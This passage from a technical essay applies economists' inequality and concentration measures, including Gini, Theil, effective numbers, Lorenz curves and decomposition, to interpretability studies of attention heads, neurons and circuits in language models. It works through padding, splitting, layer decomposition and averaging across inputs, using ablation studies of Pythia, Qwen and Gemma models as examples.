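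The proposal is reasonable if the largest units matter most. However, "underestimates" suggests that the Gini index misses a correct value, and the curves do not support that because they cross at about the top 32 percent of units. Someone interested in how much the weaker half contributes would have equally good grounds for calling the exponential distribution more concentrated.

### When disagreement disappears

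In some collections of lists, no two curves cross, so the choice of measure doesn't affect the ranking. One such collection is models with one dominant head, where the other heads split the rest equally. As the dominant head's share increases, the whole curve moves down, so every measure rises or stays the same. Another such collection is models with exactly m active heads, all with equal shares, where concentration rises as m falls. The measures can disagree only when we compare a model from one collection with a model from the other, such as A from the first and B from the second.

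According to *Extremal points of Lorenz curves and applications to inequality analysis* (Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral, 2021), two distributions from the same Pareto, lognormal, gamma or Weibull family that differ in their dispersion parameter usually have Lorenz curves that do not cross. The curves of a Pareto and an exponential distribution may cross.

*Equivalence of inequality indices in the three-dimensional model of informetric impact* (Bertoli-Barsotti, Gagolewski and colleagues, 2024) shows that if citations follow a particular model, one can calculate the Gini index and three other well-known indices from one another, so reporting more than one adds no information. In each round of the model, a new paper enters with no citations, and the papers then receive a fixed number of new ones, some at random and the rest in proportion to the citations they already have. For a given number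 of papers, the resulting shares depend on a single parameter, which equals the Gini index divided by its maximum. Raising the parameter always lowers the curve. With four papers, the shares are 35, 30, 22.5 and 12.5 percent when the parameter is 0.25, and 74.3, 16.4, 6.8 and 2.5 percent when it is 0.75.

The model fitted a large set of citation records in economics well. That is not evidence about attention heads or neurons, whose contributions do not arise by this process, but the result suggests caution about studies in which several indices agree. Jin and colleagues found that three measures of sparsity all closely followed the difficulty of mathematics problems. We would expect this if harder problems move the hidden states along something like a single family of distributions. The three measures would then amount to one finding, and they might still disagree about a different model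 or task.

### Comparing the curves first

*Comparing Income Distributions* (2021), a working paper for students and public servants, recommends looking at the Lorenz curves first if the only question is whether inequality has risen or fallen. If they do not intersect, the transfer principle is the only value judgement needed to answer it. The same order of work suits circuit analyses:

1. Calculate the top-k share for every k in both lists, or plot both Lorenz curves on the same axes.
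2. If the curves do not cross, report any index that obeys the transfer principle. The ranking does not depend on the choice, although the size of the difference does.
3. If they cross, state where, and do not rest the ranking on a single index. For A and B, one would write that A has the larger share in its top 12 heads or fewer, and B in its top 13 or more.

Baíllo and colleagues suggest showing how large a crossing is by reporting both the difference between the Gini indices and the distance between the curves. If we measure the distance as twice the total area between the curves, the two numbers are equal in size when the curves do not cross, and the distance is larger when they do. For A and B, the Gini indices differ by 0.21 but the distance is 0.35, so the crossing is substantial. If the numbers were 0.21 and 0.212, the curves would cross only slightly, and most measures would probably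 agree.

Baíllo and colleagues point out that for any two distributions whose curves do not cross, there are usually others extremely close to them whose curves do. A finite set of inputs therefore cannot prove that one model's curve is lower throughout. An author can say only that the measured curves do not cross, or that any crossing is too small to distinguish from measurement error. A single index safely summarizes the ranking only in those cases.

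## Share of units or number of units

A Lorenz curve shows the fraction of units, not the number of units, so a list of 100 units and a list of 100,000 can have the same curve. This matters whenever researchers compare a small model with a large one, or attention heads with neurons.

Suppose ten of a model's 100 units contribute 10 percent of the total each and the other 90 contribute nothing. We can increase the number of units in two ways. Padding adds 900 units that contribute nothing. Splitting divides every unit in half, giving 200 units, 20 of which contribute 5 percent each.

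| Measure | Original list | 900 inert units added | Every unit split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 100 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Gini index | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Theil index | 2.30 | 4.61 | 2.30 |
| Effective number (either kind) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Hoyer index | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Entropy divided by its maximum | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

The Gini and Theil indices depend on the share of units that do the computation, so they rise with padding but not with splitting. The effective number depends on the number of those units, so it changes with splitting but not with padding. The last two measures change with both. Li and colleagues divided entropy by its maximum to compare models with different numbers of layers, but this holds neither the share nor the number fixed.

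### Why an author has to choose

An index that obeys transfers and scaling can ignore splitting or padding, but not both. If it also obeys cloning, it must rise with padding. Suppose an index ignores padding, so that [1, 1] and [1, 1, 0, 0] have the same value. Two transfers of 0.5 turn the second list into [0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5], which must have a lower value. This list is also [1, 1] with each unit split in two, so splitting every unit reduces measured concentration.

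Experiments on a model's behaviour cannot settle whether to use the share of units or the number of units. Padding an MLP block with neurons whose outgoing weights are all zero would not change the model's output on any text. Nor would splitting each neuron into two copies that read the same inputs and each have half the original's outgoing weights. Whether either change makes the computation more concentrated, more distributed or neither depends on what the researcher wants to know.

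### The economists' case for counting

Economists who study monopoly faced this choice decades ago, and most chose the number of firms over the share. In *Measures of Concentration*, Rosenbluth (1955) distinguished concentration from inequality, which other writers had treated as the same. An industry is concentrated if a small number of firms account for most of its output, and unequal if a small percentage of firms do. If 10 percent of the firms control 95 percent of output, that 10 percent could be one firm or a hundred, and competition is much more likely with a hundred. A monopoly has the highest possible concentration but no inequality, because there is only one firm.

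Rosenbluth also showed how the two ideas are related. The sum of squared shares, which economists call the Herfindahl index, can be written as:

sum of pᵢ² = (c² + 1) / n

Here c is the standard deviation of the contributions divided by their mean, a measure of inequality. In the original list of 100 units, c² is 9, so the sum is 10/100, or 0.1. After padding, c² is 99 and the sum is 100/1,000, which is also 0.1. Padding makes the list more unequal as well as longer, and the sum stays the same because 1 + c² and the length grow by the same factor.

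Marfels (1971), in *Absolute and Relative Measures of Concentration Reconsidered*, generalized this link: each acceptable measure of concentration corresponds to a measure of inequality, and vice versa. For the measures in use here, the number of units is enough to convert one into the other:

| Measure based on shares of units | Corresponding number of units | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
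| Gini index, G | n × (1 − G) | 41 | 20 |
| Theil index, T | n / e^T | 12.3 | 20 |
| c² | n / (1 + c²) | 2.8 | 20 |
| Fraction of units needed to reach 80% | n × that fraction | 51 | 16 |

The first row is the least familiar. Its reciprocal is an index that Rosenbluth proposed and that Hall and Tideman developed again in *Measures of Concentration* (1967). A reader can use the row to work out a count from a paper's Gini index and number of units, without the original data. A Gini index of 0.90 over 100 units and one of 0.99 over 1,000 units both correspond to 10 equal contributors.

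One of the properties that Hall and Tideman also require of every concentration measure is replication: if each firm splits into k equal parts, the index should fall to 1/k of its value. The reciprocal of each effective number has this property. Kvålseth (2022), in *Measurement of market (industry) concentration based on value validity*, accepts that an index should ignore firms with no sales but rejects replication, partly because no real market ever splits in this way. This objection is weaker for neural networks, where anyone can make such a split by copying neurons. But Kvålseth is right that the exact factor of 1/k needs its own justification, because the transfer principle shows that the index must fall but not by how much.

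Hannah and Kay (1977), in *The Measurement of Concentration*, proposed another set of criteria. The four most important are that concentration should rise:

- if one industry's concentration curve, which plots cumulative share against the number of firms, largest first, lies above another's;
- if sales move from a smaller firm to a larger one;
- if two firms merge;
- if a firm of below-average size leaves the industry (and fall if one enters).

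The Gini index fails the last of these. In a teaching exercise, Economics Network's *Industry Concentration & the Hannah-Kay Axioms*, four firms sell 4,000, 3,000, 2,500 and 500. A new firm then takes 5 percent of each firm's sales. Buyers have one more supplier and every existing firm is smaller, and the effective number of firms, calculated from squared shares, rises from 3.2 to 3.5. But the Gini index rises from 0.275 to 0.36, as if the industry had become more concentrated, because the list now has a second small firm.

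Du Pisanie (2013), in *Concentration measures as an element in testing the structure-conduct-performance paradigm*, tested a dozen measures against these criteria and gives a starker example. The Gini index is 0.45 for two firms with 95 and 5 percent of a market, and also for ten firms, one with 55 percent and nine with 5 percent each. It is 0.60 for an intermediate case of five firms, one of which has 80 percent. The effective numbers of firms, computed from squared shares, are 1.1 for the two-firm market, 1.5 for the five-firm market and 3.1 for the ten-firm market, which ranks them as most economists would expect. Du Pisanie concludes that researchers should disregard or redo studies of competition that relied on the Gini index.

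That conclusion does not apply to circuits in general, because the criteria apply when the question is how many independent competitors there are. Someone who wants to know what fraction of a network is idle on a task, so that a faster version could skip that part, needs a measure that takes the idle units into account.

When lists differ in length, choosing between the share and the number of units can reverse a ranking even if no curves cross. Suppose that only ten of a model's 100 units contribute, all equally, and that only 20 of a larger model's 1,000 units do. The larger model's Lorenz curve is lower throughout, so every index that satisfies the transfer principle, scaling and cloning ranks it as more concentrated. But the smaller model's top-k share is higher at every k below 20, so every index that satisfies the transfer principle and scaling and is unaffected by padding ranks the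 smaller model as more concentrated.

Hannah and Kay held that such choices are neither right nor wrong, only suited to particular purposes, and that the choice rarely matters in practice. It made little difference to the industrial trends they studied, but it makes a large difference in two studies of language models published in 2026.

### Goodfire's neurons and the reply

The first is the dispute over whether neurons are functionally sparse. Tigges and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer in such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, instead of one large one. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a router selects a few experts to run. This model also has a shared expert in each layer that runs on every token.

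The selected experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons between them. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 (7.8 percent) that were most strongly active on each token, set the rest to zero and left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 2.9 percent. They concluded that a neuron has most of its influence when its activity is roughly in the top or bottom 3 percent of its range.

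Inneratom-ai pointed out that these sparsity figures came from a single model, and ran a similar test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense, meaning every neuron runs on every token. They allowed each model's loss to rise by up to 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons it had to keep.

In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number of neurons it could do without rose even faster, from about 23,000 to more than a million, which is why the share fell. The share also fell with size in the other three dense families, and the number rose in all of them:

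| Family | Sizes | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Whether larger models are sparser therefore depends on the measure. A larger Gemma 3 model uses a smaller share of its neurons on each token, but someone reading every neuron behind one prediction would have twenty times as many to read. In every family, the number of neurons used per prediction grows more slowly than the parameter count.

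The test's limit of 2.9 percent is relative to each model's own loss, so it is slightly stricter in absolute terms for larger models, which usually start from a lower loss. This may account for a little of the rise. The test also ranks neurons by how active they are rather than by how much they affect the output, so with a better ranking a model might stay within the limit using fewer neurons. The totals include the neurons that support everything the model predicts at a token, so they are not comparable with the roughly 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement alone.

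In the reply, inneratom-ai also questioned the 7.8 percent figure because it leaves out the shared expert, whose neurons Tigges and colleagues kept in full. Counting those neurons raised the share kept under Goodfire's rule to about 18 percent of active neurons. We would expect this if the shared expert has 512 neurons per layer, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18.1 percent. Keeping the whole shared expert also keeps any weak neurons in it. When inneratom-ai instead ranked all the active neurons together and kept the strongest, the model needed only 12 percent to stay within the same limit.

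We could also lower the share. Most of this model's experts do not run on a given token. Counting their neurons as zeros would pad the denominator and bring the share far below 7.8 percent, although the same 320 neurons would still be doing the computation. A share for a mixture-of-experts model therefore means little unless the author states which neurons are in the denominator.

Expert neurons look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from how the tokens were sorted, not from the neurons. inneratom-ai had not repeated this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's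 identity, so the result may not hold there.

None of this contradicts Tigges and colleagues' measurement, but 7.8 percent is the share for one part of one model, and it can't show whether the number of neurons that matter stays manageable as models grow. It also doesn't test Cammarata's claim that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job (counting positive and negative activations separately), which inneratom-ai plan to examine in a later study.

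### Splitting and grouping units

So far, splitting has meant dividing every unit equally. Researchers more often split or group only some units, for example by counting attention heads individually but treating each MLP block as one unit. This can raise or lower the Gini index.

Model B has 20 equally active heads and 80 idle ones, which gives it a Gini index of 0.80. If we split only the idle heads in two, there are 180 units and the index rises to 0.89. If we split only the active heads, there are 120 units and the index falls to 0.67. The effective number stays at 20 when we split the idle heads and doubles to 40 when we split the active ones.

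Economists meet the same problem when one person holds money under several names. One person can own many Bitcoin accounts, so the accounts' Gini index of 0.88 doesn't establish that Bitcoin is more unequal than any country, as commentators have claimed. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) shows that such splitting can make a population look less equal, so the measured figure isn't even a lower limit. If two people have 10 each and one of them divides the money into accounts of 9 and 1, the list changes from [10, 10] to [10, 9, 1], and the Gini index rises from 0 to 0.30.

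Yaish and colleagues also prove that no measure that obeys the transfer principle can be immune to splitting. Suppose one person owns everything and can hold it either in two accounts of 0.5 each or in accounts of 0.9 and 0.1. A measure immune to splitting must give both lists the same value. But a transfer from the larger account to the smaller turns the second list into the first, so the transfer principle requires their values to differ. They also show that the only immune measures are those that depend only on the total. If such a measure is also scale invariant, it has the same value for every list, so it can't measure concentration.

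For circuits, this means that no index can compensate for a poor choice of unit. The best alternative is an index whose errors go in a known direction. Grouping two active units always lowers the effective number, and splitting an active unit always raises it. The Gini index, by contrast, can rise or fall when units are grouped. The Economics Network exercise includes an industry of eleven firms, with sales of 3,800, 2,800, 1,300, 1,000 and 500, and six firms with 100 each. If the two largest firms merge, the Gini index rises from 0.64 to 0.73. If the firm with 500 merges with one of the smallest, the index falls to 0.61. The effective number from squared shares falls in both cases, from 3.96 to 2.15 after the first merger and to 3.94 after the second.

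When the right unit is uncertain, it is useful to know the direction of the error. Du Pisanie notes that South Africa's official statistics often count each factory separately, so a firm with five factories appears as five competitors. Firms set prices, so these counts understate concentration. An author can likewise state that if several of the counted heads in a network work as one, the true effective number is lower than reported.

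### Attention heads in Pythia and Qwen2.5

All of these problems arise in Venkatesh's comparison of the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. Venkatesh counted the heads that one must ablate to destroy 80 percent of a behaviour. The tests covered the Mary-and-John task, induction on repeated sequences, and factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is". The factual tests used two sets of questions, those that every model in the family could answer and those that the model being tested could answer.

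| Model | Query heads | Separate sets of keys and values | Mary and John | Induction | Facts the family knows | Facts the model knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 144 | 5 | no circuit | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 48 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 56 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
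| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 112 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes from the induction column that Pythia's circuit becomes more distributed as the model grows, since the number of heads in the circuit rises from 22 to 28. The circuit's share of all heads, however, falls from 5.7 percent to 2.7 percent, because the larger model has 640 more heads in total and only six more in its circuit. Both descriptions are correct, but they rest on just two models because Pythia-160M cannot do the task.

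For the facts that the whole family knows, the same conflict appears between the two larger Pythia models, where the number rises from 50 to 93 while the share falls from 13 percent to 9 percent. For the facts that each model knows, both measures fall, so there is no conflict. A count is also limited by the number of heads in the model. Pythia-160M needs 135 ablations, which is 94 percent of its heads, and it could never need more than 144. A small model can therefore have a lower count than a large one even if it uses nearly all of its heads.

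#### What one ablation removes

The two families are also hard to compare because "one head" is a larger unit in Qwen2.5. Ablating one shared set of keys and values disrupts six query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in the other two Qwen2.5 models.

Venkatesh's list of the most important heads shows the effect. On the Mary-and-John task, the top five in Qwen2.5-1.5B are heads 6 to 10 of the first layer, and heads 6 to 11 of that layer all use the same keys and values. The top five in each of the other two Qwen2.5 models also share one set of keys and values. Each top five is probably a single ablation listed five times rather than five important heads.

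On this task, Qwen2.5's count of one and Pythia's count of two to five are therefore in different units. A single ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Qwen2.5-7B disrupts six or seven query heads, whereas Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B break after two or three query heads are ablated. Some of the disrupted heads in Qwen2.5 may not matter to the task, so six or seven is an upper limit. Ablating each query head's output separately, with the shared keys and values left intact, would show how many do matter. Ablating Pythia's heads in groups of six or seven would also be a fair test.

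For induction, the choice of denominator decides which family looks more concentrated. Six ablations are 1.8 percent of Qwen2.5-1.5B's query heads, compared with 5.7 percent for Pythia-1.4B. But if each of the six removed a different set of keys and values, together they removed 10.7 percent of the model's sets, which is more than Pythia's figure. For Qwen2.5-7B, six ablations are 0.8 percent of query heads and up to 5.4 percent of sets, and Pythia-6.9B is in between at 2.7 percent. Some of the six ablations may have removed the same set, but Qwen2.5 is still less concentrated by share of sets in both comparisons if they covered at least four different ones.

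The result for facts that every model in the family can recall is more robust. One set of keys and values makes up at most 2.1 percent of the sets in any Qwen2.5 model, while Pythia's shares range from 9 to 94 percent. Counting all the query heads that one set serves gives seven, which is still far fewer than 50.

It is less clear what that one set does. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the same set in the first layer is the most important for both names and facts. The model may need it for almost any text, in which case ablating it would destroy many behaviours even though none of them is computed there. As a control, Venkatesh ablated a randomly chosen head from the middle layers, which did no damage. That shows that not every head is critical, but to find out whether the first-layer set is specific to these tasks, one would have to ablate it and test the model on unrelated text.

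#### Training and an inconsistency

Venkatesh acknowledges that the study cannot separate the effect of sharing keys and values from the effect of training. Pythia and Qwen2.5 differed in training data, training methods and tokenizers. In the factual tests, Pythia was also given sentences to complete, while Qwen2.5 was given questions to answer. Venkatesh considers sharing the simplest explanation but says a proper test would need matched models trained with and without it.

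The paper also gives two different counts for the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Its text describes the way Qwen2.5 recalls facts as changing abruptly with size, with the 0.5B model needing eight ablations and the two larger models needing one. But the table of results lists one ablation for all three models on both sets of questions, and another sentence in the text agrees with the table. Eight ablations could be as much as 17 percent of the 0.5B model's 48 sets, while one is 2 percent, so the claim of an abrupt change depends on which count is right.

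Other evidence for a change does not rely on the count. The most important head for facts is in layer 4 of the 0.5B model and in layer 0, the first layer, of the two larger models. Ablating layer 0 reduces accuracy by 36 percent in the 0.5B model, 97 percent in the 1.5B model and 93 percent in the 7B model. The unit ablated is uncertain, however, because the paper describes these figures in one place as the effect of ablating every head in the layer and in another as the effect of ablating a single shared set.

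## Combining results across layers and inputs

Venkatesh identifies both a critical layer and a critical head in Qwen2.5. A single concentration figure for all of a model's heads mixes unevenness between layers with unevenness between heads within each layer. Averaging over inputs causes a similar problem, because the average can look distributed even if each input depends on a single unit.

### Between layers and within layers

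Economists want to know how much of the world's inequality lies between countries and how much within them. Bourguignon (1979, *Decomposable Income Inequality Measures*) calls a measure decomposable if it splits exactly into a between-group part and a within-group part. The between-group part is the value the measure would have if everyone received their group's average income. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the measure's values for each group.

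The Theil index splits in this way. Suppose a model has two layers of five heads, with contributions [60, 5, 5, 5, 5] and [4, 4, 4, 4, 4]. The first layer holds 80 percent of the total and the second holds 20 percent, although each has half the heads.

- Between layers: 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193.
- Within layers: the first layer's own Theil index is 0.7005 and the second's is 0, so the weighted sum is 0.8 × 0.7005 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.560.

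These add up to 0.753, the Theil index of all ten heads. About a quarter of the concentration is therefore between the layers, and the rest comes from the one dominant head in the first layer.

The effective number from entropy also splits into a part for layers and a part for heads within layers, but these parts multiply. The ten heads have an effective number of 4.7, which is 1.65 effective layers times 2.85 effective heads per layer. This split would help interpret findings like that of Arora and colleagues, who found that MLP activations were more concentrated than MLP outputs when measured by neuron but less concentrated when measured by layer.

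The weights in the within part must be the layers' shares of the total contribution. Simply averaging the two layers' Theil indices gives 0.350 and leaves 0.403 for differences between layers, more than twice the correct figure. This error can even make the between part negative. Komarova (2026), in *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures*, gives an example with three people. Two of them form a group, with 0 and 51.7 percent of the income, and the third has 48.3 percent. The third person has almost twice the group's average, yet weighting by number of people gives a between part of −0.056, while weighting by income share gives 0.048.

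### The Gini index and overlapping layers

The Gini index is usually split by weighting each layer's own index by the layer's share of the heads times its share of the total. In the example, the within-layer part is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.22 and the between-layer part is 0.30. They add up to 0.52, the Gini index of all ten heads, but only because every head in the first layer is larger than every head in the second.

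If the second layer is [16, 1, 1, 1, 1] instead, its largest head is larger than four of the first layer's heads. The within part becomes 0.28 and the between part stays at 0.30, but the Gini index of the whole list is 0.668. The remaining 0.088 comes from the overlap between the layers.

Lambert and Decoster, in *The Gini Coefficient Reveals More*, prove for two groups that scaling up the poorer group increases the overlap term until the groups' averages are equal. This is awkward for transformers, which have many layers whose heads may contribute similar amounts. Suppose a model has 24 layers, each with head contributions of [60, 5, 5, 5, 5]. The Gini index is 0.55, and all of the inequality is within layers. But the within-layer part of the index is only 0.023 and the between-layer part is zero, so the other 96 percent is overlap. The Theil index assigns all of the inequality to the within-layer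 part.

A related fault can mislead someone who tracks concentration layer by layer. *The Census and the Second Law* (2017) notes that the Gini index can fall even though inequality has risen inside every group and stayed the same across groups. Here is a small case with two layers of four heads:

| | Before | After | Gini before | Gini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | [3, 4, 5, 20] | [1, 4, 9, 18] | 0.406 | 0.438 |
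| Layer 2 | [10, 10, 10, 10] | [9, 10, 10, 11] | 0 | 0.038 |
| All eight heads | | | 0.285 | 0.274 |

Each layer's total stays the same and its concentration rises, but concentration across the whole model falls. Four heads of layer 2 rank between the two largest heads of layer 1, so making those two more equal lowers concentration much more in the full list than within the layer. The Theil index, by contrast, rises in both layers and overall, from 0.149 to 0.158. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* calls this property subgroup consistency and explains that every additively decomposable measure has it.

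### Which measures split exactly

In *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, Shorrocks (1980) worked out which measures split exactly into within-group and between-group parts. Under fairly weak conditions, the ones that do not depend on the overall scale form the generalized entropy family, which includes the Theil index, the mean log deviation (also by Theil), and c², the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean.

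Only the two Theil indices have weights that always add up to 1. The mean log deviation weights each layer by its number of units, so a simple average of equal-sized layers would be correct, but the index is infinite if any unit contributes nothing. For c², the weight is a layer's share of the units times the square of its average contribution relative to the overall average. In the first example, the weights are 1.28 and 0.08. The within part is 2.42, which is larger than either layer's own value (1.89 and 0), so it can't be read as an average of the layers.

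Instead of an exact sum, a researcher might require only that the overall value can be calculated from each layer's size, average and index. Shorrocks (1984), in *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, shows that only transformations of the decomposable measures meet this weaker requirement. The participation ratio meets it because it can be calculated from c². The Gini index does not meet it, since replacing the second layer [16, 1, 1, 1, 1] with [10, 10, 0, 0, 0] changes the index for the whole model from 0.668 to 0.660, even though the layer's size, average and Gini index of 0.6 stay the same.

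Heikkuri and Schief (2026), in *Subgroup Decomposition of the Gini Coefficient*, have since derived a split of the Gini index that leaves no remainder. They start from different axioms, and their between-group part has a different meaning. Komarova gives an example with three units. One group has two units with shares of 53.3 and 13.3 percent, and the other has a single unit with 33.3 percent, so the groups' averages are equal. Heikkuri and Schief's between-group part is still 0.133, half of the total. It responds to any difference between the groups' distributions, so it does not show whether one layer contributes more per head than another. The Theil index is a better choice for that question.

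### The index of the average and the average of the indices

Suppose a model has two units and a researcher tests two inputs. Unit 1 does all the computation on input 1, and unit 2 does all the computation on input 2. The computation on each input is as concentrated as it can be, with an effective number of 1. But each unit's average share across the two inputs is 50 percent, so the averaged shares are even and have an effective number of 2.

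Entropy shows exactly how much the averaging has changed the result. Let pᵢₛ be unit i's share on input s, and let wₛ be the weight given to that input, with the weights adding up to 1. The average share of unit i is qᵢ, the sum of wₛ × pᵢₛ over the inputs. Then:

entropy of the average = −(sum of wₛ × pᵢₛ × ln qᵢ)

average entropy = −(sum of wₛ × pᵢₛ × ln pᵢₛ)

difference = sum of wₛ × pᵢₛ × ln(pᵢₛ / qᵢ)

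All three sums run over every unit and input. The difference is the mutual information between unit and input, which measures how much knowing the input reduces the uncertainty about which unit a randomly chosen small piece of the contribution came from. It is zero if the shares are the same on every input, and it grows as the responsible units change more from input to input. In the example, it is ln 2, or 0.693, the largest possible value for two inputs. Averaging first lowers the Theil index by the same amount.

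The averaged list alone can't show how much a model's use of its heads varies between inputs. In model B, twenty heads contribute 5 percent each on average. If all twenty contribute equally on every input, the mutual information is zero. If only one contributes on each input, and each head does so on a twentieth of the inputs, the mutual information is ln 20, or 3.0. The averaged list and its Gini index of 0.80 are the same in both cases. Similarly, the top head in model A could supply 60 percent of the contribution on every input, or all of it on 60 percent of the inputs and none on the others.

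Averaging the shares across inputs before computing the Gini index also never gives a higher value than averaging the indices, and it gives a lower one only if the ranking of the units changes between inputs. For example, inputs with shares of [80, 15, 5] and [50, 30, 20] rank the units in the same order. Their Gini indices are 0.50 and 0.20, and the averaged list has an index of 0.35, which is the mean of the two. The mutual information is 0.054, because the shares differ between the inputs.

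Averaging raw contributions instead of shares gives more weight to inputs with larger totals. If input 1 in the two-unit example has a total of 9 and input 2 has a total of 1, the combined shares are 90 and 10 percent, and the effective number is 1.4 instead of 2. The identity still holds, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

### Sparse on each token

Sparsity on each token does not imply a small fixed circuit. Goodfire's figure of 7.8 percent of neurons per token is compatible with a model that uses the same neurons every time or different ones each time. If every token used an independent random 7.8 percent, a 30-token passage would involve about 91 percent of the neurons at least once.

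Li and Subramani found that recurring neurons made up only a few percent of a typical example's circuit, which suggests that the selection of neurons changes a lot between inputs. But the circuit a method finds may change even if the model does the task the same way.

### When circuits found on different inputs differ

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by changing the inputs but not the task. The task was to copy from a repeated sequence. After "A B C D" and some unrelated words, the model sees "A B C" again and should continue with "D". They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and took all the words in a prompt from one band, except in a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They used five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and extracted three circuits for each model and condition, with new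 words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

The units were connections between heads and MLP blocks. The search method, ACDC, checks each connection and removes it if replacing its value with the value from a scrambled prompt hardly changes the output. Makou and colleagues measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

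They also tested whether the connections found in only one condition were specialized for it. They started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those unique to one, and measured the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the other four.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own condition | Gain on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
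| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

In the larger models, circuits from the same band overlap hardly more than circuits from different bands, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence of specialization. We can express this as mutual information if we treat each circuit as a list of equal contributors and assume that the circuits are the same size. In Pythia-1.4B, averaging two circuits raises the effective number of connections by 38 percent if they come from different bands and by 36 percent if they come from the same band. Almost all of the apparent dependence on the input would therefore appear even if the band stayed the same. An author who reports that the responsible units change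 with the input should also report the same measure for repeated extractions on one kind of input.

The supposedly specialized connections also help the other conditions almost as much as their own. In every model above 70M parameters, adding the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the accuracy missing from the common core. Adding the connections unique to one condition after that made almost no difference. Makou and colleagues conclude that the model has several interchangeable routes and that small differences in the inputs influence which one the search finds.

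They checked this without using the circuits, by replacing the model's internal state at the last word of one prompt with its state from a second prompt in another band. In models above 70M, the output then followed the second prompt at least 94 percent of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

The tests can detect separate mechanisms. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In the six models where direct ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

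However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1 percent on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7 percent on rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, connections again transferred well between bands, but circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. ACDC keeps or removes each connection for the whole prompt, so the study could miss differences between bands that use the same connection at different words.

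#### What counts as keeping a connection

The results also depended on how strictly the researchers tested a circuit. Many studies use a loose test, which keeps every outgoing connection of a component if the circuit includes at least one of them. Makou and colleagues compared this with a stricter test that keeps only the selected connections. For the core shared by all conditions, accuracy was 22 percentage points higher under the looser test in Pythia-70M and 85 points higher in Pythia-1.4B. Using the looser test but counting only the selected connections therefore makes a computation look more concentrated than it is, because the circuit tested is larger than the one counted.

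#### The same heads with different signals

Changing the structure of a prompt may have a larger effect than changing how common its words are. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each Mary-and-John prompt by finding the signals that make each attention head attend where it does. In GPT-2 small, the circuits averaged 85 components, counted separately at each word, and 154 connections. They fell into two clusters by which name came first. In Pythia-160M, the circuits clustered by the wording of the sentence instead.

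GPT-2 small used many of the same heads for both name orders, including one that copies the right name to the output, but that head received different signals in each order. When the right name came second, four earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair. When it came first, the copying head relied on more general cues about repeated structure. A list of contributions by head could miss this difference, because it could be identical for the two orders and so have zero mutual information with name order.

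Franco and colleagues' evidence that these mechanisms are different is weaker than Makou and colleagues' evidence that theirs are the same. Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit found with one name order works on the other. Language models wrote and scored the descriptions of the signals, and only 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that passed a statistical test.

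## Testing a concentration figure against noise and redundancy

Measurement error alone can make a list of contributions look moderately concentrated. Even an exact list may not show whether the heads can replace one another or are all needed.

### What noise alone produces

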